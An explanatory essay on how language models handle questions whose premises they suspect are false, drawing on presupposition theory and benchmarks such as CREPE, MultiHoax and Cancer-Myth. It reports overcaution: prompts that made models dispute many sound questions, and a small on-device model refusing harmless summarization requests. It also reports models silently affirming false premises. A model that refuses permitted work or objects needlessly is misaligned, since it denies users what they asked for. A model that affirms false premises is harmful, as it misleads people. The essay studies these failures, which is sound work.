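# How a language model should handle a premise it suspects is false but cannot refute

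## Presuppositions, and doubt without disproof

People's questions often take something for granted, and sometimes that assumption is false. In an invented example, someone asks a language model, "Why was the 2016 trial of zinc lozenges for colds retracted?" The model can describe several trials of zinc lozenges but recalls no retraction. There may still have been one, since the notice may be missing from the training data or the model may not have retained it. The model therefore has some reason to doubt the premise but cannot refute it from memory alone.

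A question's presuppositions, or premises, are the things it takes for granted. The zinc question has at least two. "The 2016 trial" presupposes that there was such a trial, and only one that the asker could mean. "Why was it retracted" presupposes that the journal retracted it. A question is a false-premise question if at least one of its presuppositions is false, and a sound question otherwise.

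Ordinary words introduce presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a long list of these triggers, including "know", "stop", "before", proper names, and phrases that begin with "the", and describes it as only a small sample. "China has stopped stockpiling metals" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. Because triggers are so common, nearly every question carries several premises. Almost all of them are harmless, and nobody would put up with a model that queried each one.

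The usual way to find a presupposition is the negation test, which involves negating a sentence and seeing which of its claims survive. The test needs a statement, so one applies it to the statements that could answer the question. For example, "It was because of faked data that the journal retracted the trial" becomes "It wasn't because of faked data that the journal retracted the trial." The negated sentence no longer gives faked data as the reason, but it still implies that the journal retracted the trial. So does "Maybe it was because of faked data that the journal retracted the trial." The encyclopedia recommends trying several such contexts, because negation alone can mislead. "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty" both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't.

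Another test for a presupposition is whether a listener can sensibly object, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that." The philosopher Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, adapts it from the linguist Kai von Fintel's *Would you Believe It?* (2004) and traces it to work by Shanon in 1976. If someone says, "I'm picking my guru up at the airport," a listener can reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you had a guru." It would be silly to object that way to the airport trip, because that is what the speaker meant to convey. The zinc question's premise passes easily, since a listener could reply, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know the journal had retracted it." Yablo thinks passing the test is at best sufficient for being a presupposition, so a premise that fails may still be one.

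An ordinary denial does not challenge a sentence's premise. In a Stanford course handout, Potts gives the example "Sam quit smoking." A listener who answers "No, he didn't" still treats it as settled that Sam used to smoke. To dispute that, the listener has to interrupt the conversation, as with "wait a minute," and raise the premise separately.

### Common ground and accommodation

Philosophers of language use the idea of common ground to explain why a premise becomes accepted in a conversation when nobody objects to it. In *Common Ground*, Stalnaker (2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe this, and so on. Acceptance is weaker than belief. To accept something is to treat it as true for some reason, which may only be to keep an argument or a plan moving.

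Presuppositions add to the common ground, as assertions do. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named this process accommodation. If somebody says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition comes into being at once, within limits and as long as nobody objects. The "score" of a conversation therefore tends to shift so that whatever people have said counts as proper. Lewis contrasts this with baseball, where a batter who walks to first base after three balls is wrong and the count stays at three.

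Accepting a presupposition without comment is harmless most of the time and saves effort. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob had never heard of a sister, but now both treat her existence as settled. Bob is being reasonable, because Alice surely knows whether she has a sister. *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006) describes two circumstances in which listeners go along like this. They may have no opinion on the point and trust the speaker to know, or they may not care about the point and prefer to keep the conversation smooth.

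Neither fits the zinc question well. The asker may be looking at the retraction notice or half-remembering a headline about some other study, and the model cannot tell which. The retraction is also central to the question, since it is what the asker wants explained.

But relevance does separate the two premises of the zinc question. Stalnaker imagines Alice at a party saying that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob can see who she means, knows that the glass holds Perrier, and may well let the mistake pass. When Alice looks at Bob's baby daughter and asks "how old is he?", the straightforward response is to correct her. If the zinc trial came out in 2015 and the model can tell which trial the asker means, the wrong year is like the martini, and the model can correct it in passing or let it go. A false belief that a journal withdrew the trial is a much more serious error to leave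 uncorrected.

Now suppose the model replies that reviewers found errors in how the trial assigned patients to groups. The reply doesn't state that the journal retracted the paper, but it makes sense only if the journal did. This is silent acceptance, which means answering a false-premise question as if the premise were true. The asker still has the premise, and now also has a reason for it and what looks like a second party's agreement. Stalnaker's Bob can accept something without believing it, but a person reading a model's answer can't tell acceptance from belief.

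Readers may not catch the error themselves. *Recalling presupposed information* (Masia and colleagues, 2023) describes presupposed material as information that does not attract attention or prompt critical judgment. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) cites research in which presuppositions often persuaded people more than direct assertions did. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions, concludes that accommodation is the wrong strategy for a language model whose knowledge is missing or uncertain. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which other reply the model should give.

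### Kaplan's cooperative answers

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models, in programs that let people query a database in plain English. Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) gives a hypothetical exchange with a typical system of the time. The user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system answers "Nil". The user then asks whether anyone failed (no), how many people passed (zero), and whether the course was given that term (no). Every answer is correct, but after the first two the user would reasonably think that the course ran and nobody failed it. Kaplan called this stonewalling.

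In Kaplan's account, a question presupposes a proposition if all of its possible direct answers entail it, and *presumes* the proposition if all but one do. The CIS500 question presumes that the course took place, because "nil" is the only answer that would be true even if it did not. But a person who knew that there had been no course would already know the answer and have no reason to ask, so a cooperative listener can infer that the asker believes the course took place. If the listener detects that this belief is false, Kaplan argues, the listener has to correct it, because saying nothing implicitly confirms it.

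The zinc question is the harder case by the same definition. Any reason a model could give for the retraction entails that the retraction happened, so if it didn't, no direct answer is true. The database's answer was misleading but correct, whereas a model that gives a reason for a retraction that never happened produces an answer that is both misleading and false.

Kaplan also built a system, CO-OP, that made the corrections. It turned each query into a graph. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" became four linked sets: students, Fs, Linguistics and courses. Kaplan observed that the asker presumes every connected piece of this graph to be non-empty: that there are students, that there are Linguistics courses, that some students got Fs, and so on through nine pieces. When the full query found something, CO-OP just answered. When it found nothing, CO-OP ran the pieces as separate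 queries and reported the smallest one that failed, for instance "I don't know of any linguistics courses." The checking therefore added no work when the full query succeeded, and it needed no knowledge of the subject beyond the database and a lexicon. Kaplan tried CO-OP on a live database at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and wrote more about the approach in *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982).

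The principle applies to language models, but the method mostly does not. A university's course register is close to complete, so a course that is missing from it almost certainly did not run. A model's memory is much less complete, so a claim's absence from it is much weaker evidence that the claim is false. Kaplan's rule covers what a listener should do after detecting a false belief, and the model with the zinc question has not detected one.

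### Three states of the answerer, and five replies

Setting aside premises that the model knows to be true, its position can be any of the following.

- It knows that the premise is false. A search has just returned the journal's own current record of the trial, say, and the paper stands.
- It suspects that the premise is false. It recalls the trial and later papers that rely on it, and nothing about a withdrawal. This is a suspected premise: one that the model thinks may be false but has no evidence strong enough to refute.
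- It has no view. The trial appeared in a small journal and the model remembers nothing about it, so the lack of any remembered retraction tells it nothing.

A model that suspects a premise is false and a model that has no view on it could both truthfully write "I recall no retraction." They differ in whether the model would probably have recalled a retraction if there had been one. This difference is a matter of degree, and a model can misjudge which position it is in.

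The model then has five options, some of which it can combine. It can accept the premise and explain the retraction. It can flag the premise as doubtful without calling it false, for example by saying "I'm not aware that this trial was retracted." It can ask where the user read about the retraction, or which trial the user means. It can search, if it has the tools, and decide how to respond after seeing the results. Or it can reject the premise and state that no journal retracted the trial. A model might, for example, search, find nothing decisive, and then flag the premise.

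At the extremes, a model can accept a false premise without comment (silent acceptance), which models do in practice, or reject a true one (a false alarm), for example by telling someone who has read a retraction notice that no such notice exists. A model could eliminate either mistake by always accepting or always rejecting premises, so a policy should be judged on both mistakes together. The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does and how likely the premise is to be false.

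### Base rate, calibration and AUROC

Measuring that likelihood takes three concepts. One is the base rate, the share of questions in a given setting that have a false premise. Suppose a service has a base rate of 5%, or 50 of every 1,000 questions. A checking program catches 80% of those 50, making 40 correct objections, and wrongly objects to 10% of the 950 sound questions, making 95 wrong ones. Only about 30% of its objections are right. If the same program runs on a test set in which half of the 1,000 questions have false premises, it makes 400 correct objections and 50 wrong ones, so about 89% are right. A test set full of false premises can therefore make a checker look far more trustworthy than it would be in daily use. The base rate is also the natural starting point for a model that has no view of a premise, since it has nothing else to go on.

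A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it puts the chance of a false premise at 70% for each of 100 questions, about 70 of them should have one. If only 40 do, the model doubts premises too readily. Calibration alone is not enough. In the service above, a model that gave every question a 5% chance of a false premise would be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would not help identify which questions had one.

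AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that missing ability. It is the chance that a signal ranks a random false-premise question as more doubtful than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For example, a model might give doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two false-premise questions, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three sound ones. The question at 0.9 outranks all three sound ones and the question at 0.4 outranks two, so five of the six pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83 but change the calibration. A signal can therefore sort questions well and still give no usable probability that the zinc trial's retraction never happened.

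## How models find premises, and how often they let false ones pass

A model has to identify a question's premises before it can evaluate them. Systems that look for false premises usually do this in a separate step, in which a language model lists the question's assumptions and then checks them one at a time. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested several such systems in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* and published the prompts. One method, which Wang and Blanco proposed in 2025, would handle the zinc question as follows.

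The model starts by turning the question into a statement, without answering it. "Why was the 2016 trial of zinc lozenges for colds retracted?" might become "A journal retracted the 2016 trial of zinc lozenges for colds for some reason." The reason should stay vague. If the model wrote "because of faked data", it would be inventing an answer, and the next step would list faked data among the user's assumptions.

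The model then splits the statement into single claims, each a full sentence that it can check alone. The list should include implicit assumptions, and the prompt recommends thinking about what the asker intends. For the zinc question, a good list would be:

- There was a trial of zinc lozenges for colds.
- The trial dates from 2016.
- Only one trial fits that description.
- A journal published the trial.
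- The journal later retracted it.
- The journal had a reason.

Before fact-checking this list, it helps to mark which claims the user assumes and which the user is asking about, a step the published prompts skip. All six claims survive the negation test, so the user assumes all six and asks only for the reason. "Did a journal retract the 2016 zinc trial?" produces nearly the same list, but here the user is asking whether the retraction happened. If it didn't, the model can simply answer "no", and it would be odd to accuse the user of a false assumption.

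A longer list of premises also increases the chance of a false alarm, because the checker may wrongly reject any true premise on it. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true premises, and its errors are independent. A question with six true premises then has a 26% chance of drawing at least one false objection (1 − 0.95⁶). For the zinc question, it makes sense to spend most of the effort on the fifth claim, since the whole question depends on it and it is the only one the model has a reason to doubt.

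### Premises that extraction misses

The doubtful premise in the zinc question is easy to extract because it is there in the wording, but many false premises are harder to see. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) collected questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and sorted a sample of 50 with false premises by type. Only 6% were plain claims that something exists, the kind that a phrase beginning with "the" often implies. Another 22% were false links between facts, often causal ones. One asker wondered why, in today's high-tech world, we can't reproduce Roman concrete or Damascus steel. The top reply explained that the obstacle is the loss of the exact recipe, not technology. The asker never wrote that technology was the obstacle, so a model that went through the question phrase by phrase could list "we have advanced technology" and "we can't reproduce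 Roman concrete" and miss the mistaken link between them.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the asker holds the premise. Another Reddit user asked how executives can sit on the boards of several Fortune 500 companies. The asker may believe that a board seat is a full-time job, or may just want to know how the executives manage their schedules. Yu and colleagues give this question as an example of the ambiguity that remained even after careful annotation.

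Other premises become clear only after some reasoning. *MultiHoax* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) asks which Iranian wrestler won the men's freestyle 125 kg gold at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. A model can extract the premise that an Iranian wrestler won that event at those Games, but it can't check the premise until it works out that the Games were Rio 2016. The premise is false, because Iran's only freestyle gold in Rio was Hassan Yazdani's at 74 kg.

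Personal detail can hide a premise too. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a question from someone whose breast cancer was diagnosed five years ago. The person describes six rounds of chemotherapy and severe knee pain, and asks when "this chemotherapy pain" will end. Most of these claims are about the patient's own life, and the model should accept them, as Stalnaker's Bob accepts that Alice has a sister. The doubtful claim, that chemotherapy is causing the pain, is in the three quoted words. In another example, someone says their aunt, who has no symptoms, has decided to skip her cervical cancer screening, and asks which other screenings she could focus on. The belief that people without symptoms can skip screening is in the story around the request, and the request itself doesn't strictly presuppose it, so a model that extracted premises only from the final sentence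 would miss it.

### Natural, written and multi-step questions

Benchmarks for false premises differ mainly in where their questions come from. Questions that people have really asked show the mistakes they make, but somebody has to decide which questions contain a false premise. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, searched Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, for premises that a given source text could not verify. A later benchmark, (QA)², also uses search queries, with equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions. Shafiei and colleagues object that some of its premises may change from false to true. For example, one query asks when a season of the cartoon *Steven Universe* is coming to Hulu, and the right response depends on the date.

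CREPE has about 8,400 labeled questions. To avoid researching each one from scratch, Yu and colleagues relied on the forum's most upvoted reply. Two annotators judged whether that reply pointed out a false premise, and a third settled disagreements. This tied the labels to how other readers had understood the question, but it also means that a false premise counts only if the top reply challenged it. Models in 2022 were moderately good at finding the presuppositions in these questions but struggled to predict whether they were true, largely because they had trouble retrieving the right evidence.

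Researchers can also write false-premise questions deliberately. FalseQA (2023) contains questions such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" Early language models often accepted these premises, but by 2025, according to Shafiei and colleagues, newer models handled them easily. Another set, Syn-QA², swaps names in true facts to produce questions such as what year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. Questions like these are easy to produce and have clear answers, but few people would ask them. A model can also do well on them by detecting absurdity, which would not help with the zinc question because a retraction is not absurd.

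MultiHoax questions combine written premises with several steps of reasoning. In February 2025 Shafiei and colleagues gave six models 700 such questions, each with three plausible wrong answers and the correct one, "I do not know". Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose it 46% of the time, Gemini 2.0 Pro 29%, GPT-4o 23% and a small DeepSeek model 5%. Random guessing would score 25%. The test has no sound questions, though, so a model that always answered "I do not know" would get full marks.

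The researchers also asked the models why they had chosen "I do not know". Claude cited the false premise 23% of the time and GPT-4o 25%. GPT-4o's 25% is higher than its first score, so these must be percentages of the "I do not know" answers, not of all 700 questions. On that reading, Claude recognized the false premise in only about 11% of the questions. In the rest, it either picked a wrong name or gave its own lack of knowledge as the reason for its answer.

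These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the choice of questions still matters as much as the choice of model. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash two of the sets with no warning about false premises, it ignored or reinforced about 15% of the false premises in (QA)² and 69% of those in Cancer-Myth, so no single figure describes how often models let false premises pass. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, also let them pass. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tests these models on claims presupposed to varying degrees and finds that their incorrect responses are more likely to reinforce a false belief than to challenge it.

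### How common false premises are

Estimates of how often questions contain false premises range from under 5% to about 25%, and much of the spread comes from what each team counted. Yu and colleagues found false premises in 25% of CREPE's test questions, including cases where the top reply rejected only part of what the asker assumed. Another team used the same forum but excluded such cases, and found 10%.

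Wang and colleagues cite 21% from Kim, Pavlick and colleagues as a comparable figure for natural questions, but that is the share of *unanswerable* questions in Natural Questions that Kim's team could explain by an unverifiable premise. It excludes sound, answerable questions, and an unverifiable premise may still be true. When Yu and colleagues applied their own definition to Natural Questions, they found a false premise in fewer than 5% of the questions. They think the figure is low because the collection's creators had filtered it heavily.

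The most relevant estimate for chatbots comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues labeled 100 of its questions by hand and found false premises in about 13%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 21%, but 13% is still a better starting point for a general-purpose assistant than the 50% or 100% found in many benchmarks.

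The rate of false premises probably differs by subject. Wang and colleagues expect it to be higher in medicine and law, where users often lack background knowledge. It may also change within a conversation. In *What Patients Really Ask*, Xiong, Jia and Wong (2026) collected everyday questions about medication and found that a considerable portion contained incorrect assumptions. Whether a question contained one depended heavily on how much was wrong in the questions before it. If that holds generally, a model should be quicker to suspect a premise from a user who has already made several mistakes.

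### Cancer-Myth and the cautious prompt

Zhu and colleagues built Cancer-Myth after three cancer physicians rated answers to 25 real patient questions. The physicians gave the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, an average of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the medical social workers who originally replied. But they noticed that the models often left patients' misconceptions uncorrected.

The researchers collected 994 myths about cancer and had a language model write patient questions around each one. A model then answered the questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers. The researchers kept a question only if the answer failed to recognize the false premise. They repeated the process with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and physicians reviewed 888 of the questions. The physicians confirmed a false premise and a sound correction for 585, which became the benchmark. In another 150, about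 one in six of those reviewed, they found no false premise, although the models that wrote and screened the questions had treated them as having one. The researchers discarded the remaining 153.

None of the 17 models in the 2026 version corrected more than 43% of the false premises. GPT-5 corrected 42.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet 40.0% and GPT-4o 5.8%. Because the researchers kept only questions that a model had already failed, these rates don't show how often patients in general get an uncorrected answer. The selection also put GPT-4o at a particular disadvantage, since about half of the original pool were questions it had failed. The questions look fairly realistic, however. When ten language researchers saw each one paired with a real patient question, they picked out the real one 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

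Zhu and colleagues then tried to make the models more careful. They used GEPA, a method in which a language model revises a prompt based on feedback about its failures and keeps the versions that score best. They also added a cautious "monitor" to MDAgents, a system in which several copies of a model discuss a medical case. They used the 150 sound questions to measure false alarms.

| System | False premises corrected, before and after | Sound questions disputed, before and after |
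|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, optimized prompt | 12% → 68% | 12% → 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, optimized prompt | 41% → 88% | 4% → 32% |
| GPT-4o in MDAgents, added monitor | 2% → 81% | 10% → 65% |

According to the paper's abstract, systems in the prompt experiment corrected 80% of false premises and disputed 41% of sound questions, but no single system in the results produced both figures. The optimized prompts also lowered scores on five other medical benchmarks by an average of about 10% in relative terms.

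Part of this change is a greater readiness to object. A standard measure from signal detection theory, d′, separates that readiness from the ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. It converts the two rates to positions on a bell curve and takes the distance between them, so a system that objects equally often to both kinds scores 0. Gemini's d′ goes from about 1.5 to 1.6, so the new prompt mostly made it object more. GPT-4o's goes from 0 to about 0.7, so the prompt also made it somewhat better at telling the two kinds apart. These figures are rough because only complete corrections counted as successes, while any mistaken objection counted as a false alarm.

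At a realistic base rate of false premises, the optimized prompt would produce more false alarms than corrections. Suppose 130 of 1,000 questions have false premises, and Gemini 2.5 Pro performs as it did in this experiment. With the plain prompt, it would make about 53 correct objections and 35 wrong ones. With the optimized prompt, it would make about 114 correct objections and 278 wrong ones. Ordinary sound questions should cause fewer false alarms than the 150 in the experiment, all of which had already fooled a language model, but a service would need to measure the false-alarm rate on its own questions before adopting the optimized prompt.

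The trade-off also depends on what the prompt's designers optimize for. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash on 100 false-premise questions and 100 sound ones. Given only the question, the model fully corrected 29% of the false premises and disputed none of the sound questions. A prompt tuned only on false-premise questions raised the correction rate to 97%, but then 75% of the answers to sound questions either disputed a premise or consisted mostly of needless doubt. A prompt tuned on both kinds corrected 50% of the false premises and produced such answers to only 3% of the sound questions. If 13% of questions had false premises, this prompt would add about 27 corrections and 26 false alarms per 1,000 questions, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed false premise does compared with a false alarm.

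Wang and colleagues graded answers from 1 to 5, with 3 for an answer that questions a false premise without rejecting it. Across all the methods they tried with Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, no more than 3% of answers to false-premise questions received a 3. The model nearly always either went along with the premise or declared it false. The scarcity of 3s isn't necessarily a fault, because a firm correction is the best reply to a myth that physicians can refute. But benchmarks of this kind show little about how models handle a premise they can only suspect is false, and training a model to maximize such scores wouldn't teach it to flag one.

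### A small model on a laptop

Small models that run on a user's own device store less knowledge, and often no second system checks their answers. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple makes available to app developers. They gave it 110 questions with false premises, some of them about things that don't exist, and 150 sound questions as controls. The model confidently answered 69.1% of the false-premise questions and declined or challenged the rest. It wrongly refused one of the controls (0.7%).

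Three other models of similar size did much better, giving confident made-up answers to 26.4% (Gemma), 12.7% (Llama) and 7.3% (Ministral) of the same false premises, so small size alone doesn't explain the Apple model's result. However, the researchers counted an answer as confident only if the model rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100, so these figures leave out any premise a model accepted with a lower rating. The Apple model rates nearly everything close to 99, so the cutoff excludes few of its answers, and the comparison may make the other models look better than they are.

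The same model refused 18.4% of harmless requests to summarize a text, while the other three refused none. A model can therefore be too cautious on one task and too trusting on another, and adjusting its overall level of caution would probably not fix both.

### Why models go along

A model may accept a false premise because it lacks the relevant knowledge, or it may have that knowledge and go along anyway, as listeners do when they accommodate. One way to tell these apart is to ask about the premise directly. If the model answers that no journal retracted the trial, but explains the retraction when a question assumes one, it is accommodating. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* makes this kind of comparison, using direct and loaded questions about politics.

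There is good evidence that accommodation is part of the explanation. *MedRedFlag* (2026) compares models with clinicians on more than 1,100 health questions from Reddit that called for redirecting the asker. Models often answered the question as asked even when they had detected the problem with its premise. GPT-4o's improvement on Cancer-Myth is also consistent with accommodation. The optimized prompt made the model better at telling false premises from sound ones without teaching it any oncology, so the model must already have had knowledge that it wasn't using.

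*Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) proposes an account of this kind for harmful beliefs. On this view, models go wrong because they accommodate too readily and show too little epistemic vigilance, which is a listener's guard against being misinformed, and teaching them more facts would not change that habit. MDAgents may be an extreme case. Zhu and colleagues suspect that its role-played discussions encourage the model to proceed on the patient's assumptions, which would explain why MDAgents did worse on Cancer-Myth than GPT-4o alone.

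Lack of knowledge also matters. CREPE's models had trouble because they could not find the relevant evidence, and on MultiHoax even the models that declined to answer mostly gave lack of knowledge as their reason. The plausibility of a premise may matter too. Models from 2025 easily caught FalseQA's absurd premises but missed most of MultiHoax's believable ones, although those also took several steps to check. An implausible claim is both easier to refute from general knowledge and more likely to raise suspicion, so either explanation could account for an effect of plausibility.

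When a model accepts a premise it suspects is false, both causes contribute. The model with the zinc question lacks the fact that would settle the matter, so it can't correct the user however vigilant it is. But it explains the retraction only if it also defaults to treating whatever it can't refute as true. Developers could change that default without teaching the model anything about zinc, although the Cancer-Myth experiments suggest that a crude change will produce many false alarms.

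People miss false premises too. Erickson and Mattson (1981) asked volunteers how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered "two", although they knew that the story is about Noah. This effect, called the Moses illusion, depends on the wrong name being close to the right one, and people readily notice the error if the question is about Nixon instead. Models' trouble with believable premises looks similar but may have a different cause. The illusion shows that, in people at least, silently accepting a false premise is weak evidence of ignorance. Someone who falls for the Moses question can usually correct it as soon as a friend says "Moses?" The same prompt would not help a model with the zinc question, because the model has no stored fact about the retraction.

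## What a model's confidence reveals about a premise

A model with no stored fact about the zinc retraction may still process a question about it differently from a question about a retraction it knows well. Researchers have looked for such differences in the probabilities a model gives to its own words, its answers to questions about itself, and its internal activations. A signal that reliably identified false premises would let a developer decide when the model should check or flag a premise.

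### How to compute each signal

The measure of confidence that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigns to its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the three tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the average of their logarithms is about −0.28, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.76 per token. A higher average means the model is more confident in its answer.

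The model computes these probabilities given the question, including its premise, so they can be high even when the premise is false. If a user asks why a paper was retracted, a model can answer "Reviewers found errors in the data" with high confidence because that is a likely reason for a retraction, whether or not the paper was retracted.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) distinguishes two kinds of self-assessment. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it tries to answer a question, that it can answer correctly. P(True) is its estimate that an answer it has already written is right. A simple way to get P(IK) is to ask the model "Can you correctly answer the following question?" and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, P(IK) is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.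 P(True) is calculated the same way, except that the model also sees its answer.

Neither of these mentions the premise. A direct premise check asks the model whether the question rests on a false or mistaken premise and again compares "yes" with "no".

A hidden-state probe scores a question using the model's internal numbers instead of its words. As a model reads a question, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the numbers for the prompt's last token, computed before the model has written anything. Researchers choose the weights that best separate false-premise questions from sound ones in a labeled set. A simpler version averages the hidden states for each kind of question and scores a new question by where its hidden state falls along the line between the two averages. Both versions require labeled examples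 and access to the model's hidden states, which an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

Slobodkin and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence that probes might work. They found that models confidently answered unanswerable questions even though their hidden states encoded that the questions had no answer.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared all these signals on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5). The first test used SelfAware, a benchmark that mixes factual questions with questions that have no definite answer, many of them philosophical. Each model received up to 150 of each kind. Wagner sorted the questions into those the model answered correctly, those it could have answered but got wrong, and those that nobody could answer.

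Answer confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. It was much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones (0.54 to 0.67), even after Wagner trained a small classifier on it. On a standardized scale, Gemma's average confidence was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Low confidence therefore couldn't show whether the model had answered incorrectly or the question had no answer.

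A probe trained to detect answerability did the opposite. On Gemma, its average scores were 0.90 for questions the model got right, 0.86 for those it got wrong and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. Wagner worried that this pattern arose because the training labels put right and wrong answers in the same class. But when Wagner left the wrongly answered questions out of the training data, the probe still separated them from the unanswerable ones almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98).

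Across the five models, the probe's AUROC for answerability was 0.97 to 0.99, but much of that comes from how the questions are worded. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and the two sets differ in topic and vocabulary. Wagner trained a classifier only on which words each question contained, without using a language model, and it reached 0.87, so a probe could score almost as well by detecting that a question sounds philosophical.

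To get around this, Wagner tested the SelfAware probe for Gemma on ordinary factual questions about countries, half of which did not exist. These questions shared no wording with SelfAware's philosophical questions, and the probe's AUROC fell to 0.76. Answer confidence did better, at 0.90, because the model was less confident when the country's name was invented. Like the result on FalseQA's absurd questions, though, this wouldn't help with the zinc question, which contains nothing strange.

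### False premises in real questions

CREPE is a fairer test, since its false-premise and sound questions come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner gave each model 500 questions of each kind. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models for both CREPE and SelfAware.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence, as computed | not reported | 0.49–0.58 |
| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
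| P(IK) | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Direct premise check | not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words in the question only | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Trained probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Probe using the difference of averages | not reported | 0.74–0.78 |
| Probe trained on SelfAware only | not applicable | 0.65–0.70 |

A model's confidence in its answer is close to useless for detecting a false premise. The models explained false claims about as fluently as true ones. However, the prompt asked for an answer in a few words, and answers were cut off after 24 tokens, while the forum's questions normally call for a paragraph. Confidence in a longer answer might be more informative.

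Asking about the premise directly helped somewhat. Four of the models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. The models mostly rated the questions as sound. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen's ratings averaged 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for false-premise ones, on a scale where 1 means certainly sound.

The best probes reached 0.74 to 0.78, so they ranked a false-premise question above a sound one in about three pairs out of four. Wagner concludes that the hidden state contains information about false premises that no output signal recovers. The scores support that, but they probably exaggerate the probes' advantage, because these probes trained on labeled CREPE questions and the direct premise check had no training. A probe trained only on SelfAware scored 0.65 to 0.70, which is within 0.03 of the direct premise check on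 four of the five models. Some of the best probes' lead may therefore come from learning which kinds of mistake people make on this forum, and a probe for medical questions would probably need medical examples.

Another of Wagner's experiments is closer to the zinc question because it tests gaps in a model's own knowledge. The models judged statements about the capitals, languages and currencies of countries, including some, such as Nauru and Comoros, that small models know little about. Internal signals identified the unfamiliar countries with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, while output uncertainty scored 0.42 to 0.55, close to chance. So a model's activations can show that a subject is unfamiliar even when its answer doesn't. That could help distinguish a model that has no view of a premise from one that has a reason to doubt it. But the sets were small, with 28 to 59 groups of statements each,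 and knowing little about a country's capital is simpler than knowing too little to judge a retraction.

### What happened when models were told to object

A weak signal can still be useful if it changes what the model does. Wagner tested this on 120 false-premise and 120 sound CREPE questions that were not in the probe's training data, and fixed the hypotheses and design before running the experiment. One prompt asked only for an answer, and the other, the challenge prompt, added an instruction to briefly point out any false assumption instead of answering.

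With the plain prompt, Llama-3.1-8B disputed none of the false premises. With the challenge prompt, it disputed 74% of them, but it also disputed 57% of the sound questions. Some of its objections were wrong, such as the claim that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen disputed 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions, so its objections did not help identify false premises.

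Wagner then gave the challenge prompt to the 35% of questions that the probe rated most doubtful, and the plain prompt to the rest. For comparison, Wagner also chose 35% of the questions at random.

| Questions given the challenge prompt | Llama-3.1-8B: false premises / sound questions disputed | Qwen2.5-7B: false premises / sound questions disputed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| All | 74% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
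| Random 35% | 26% / 20% | 27% / 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% / 14% | 41% / 16% |

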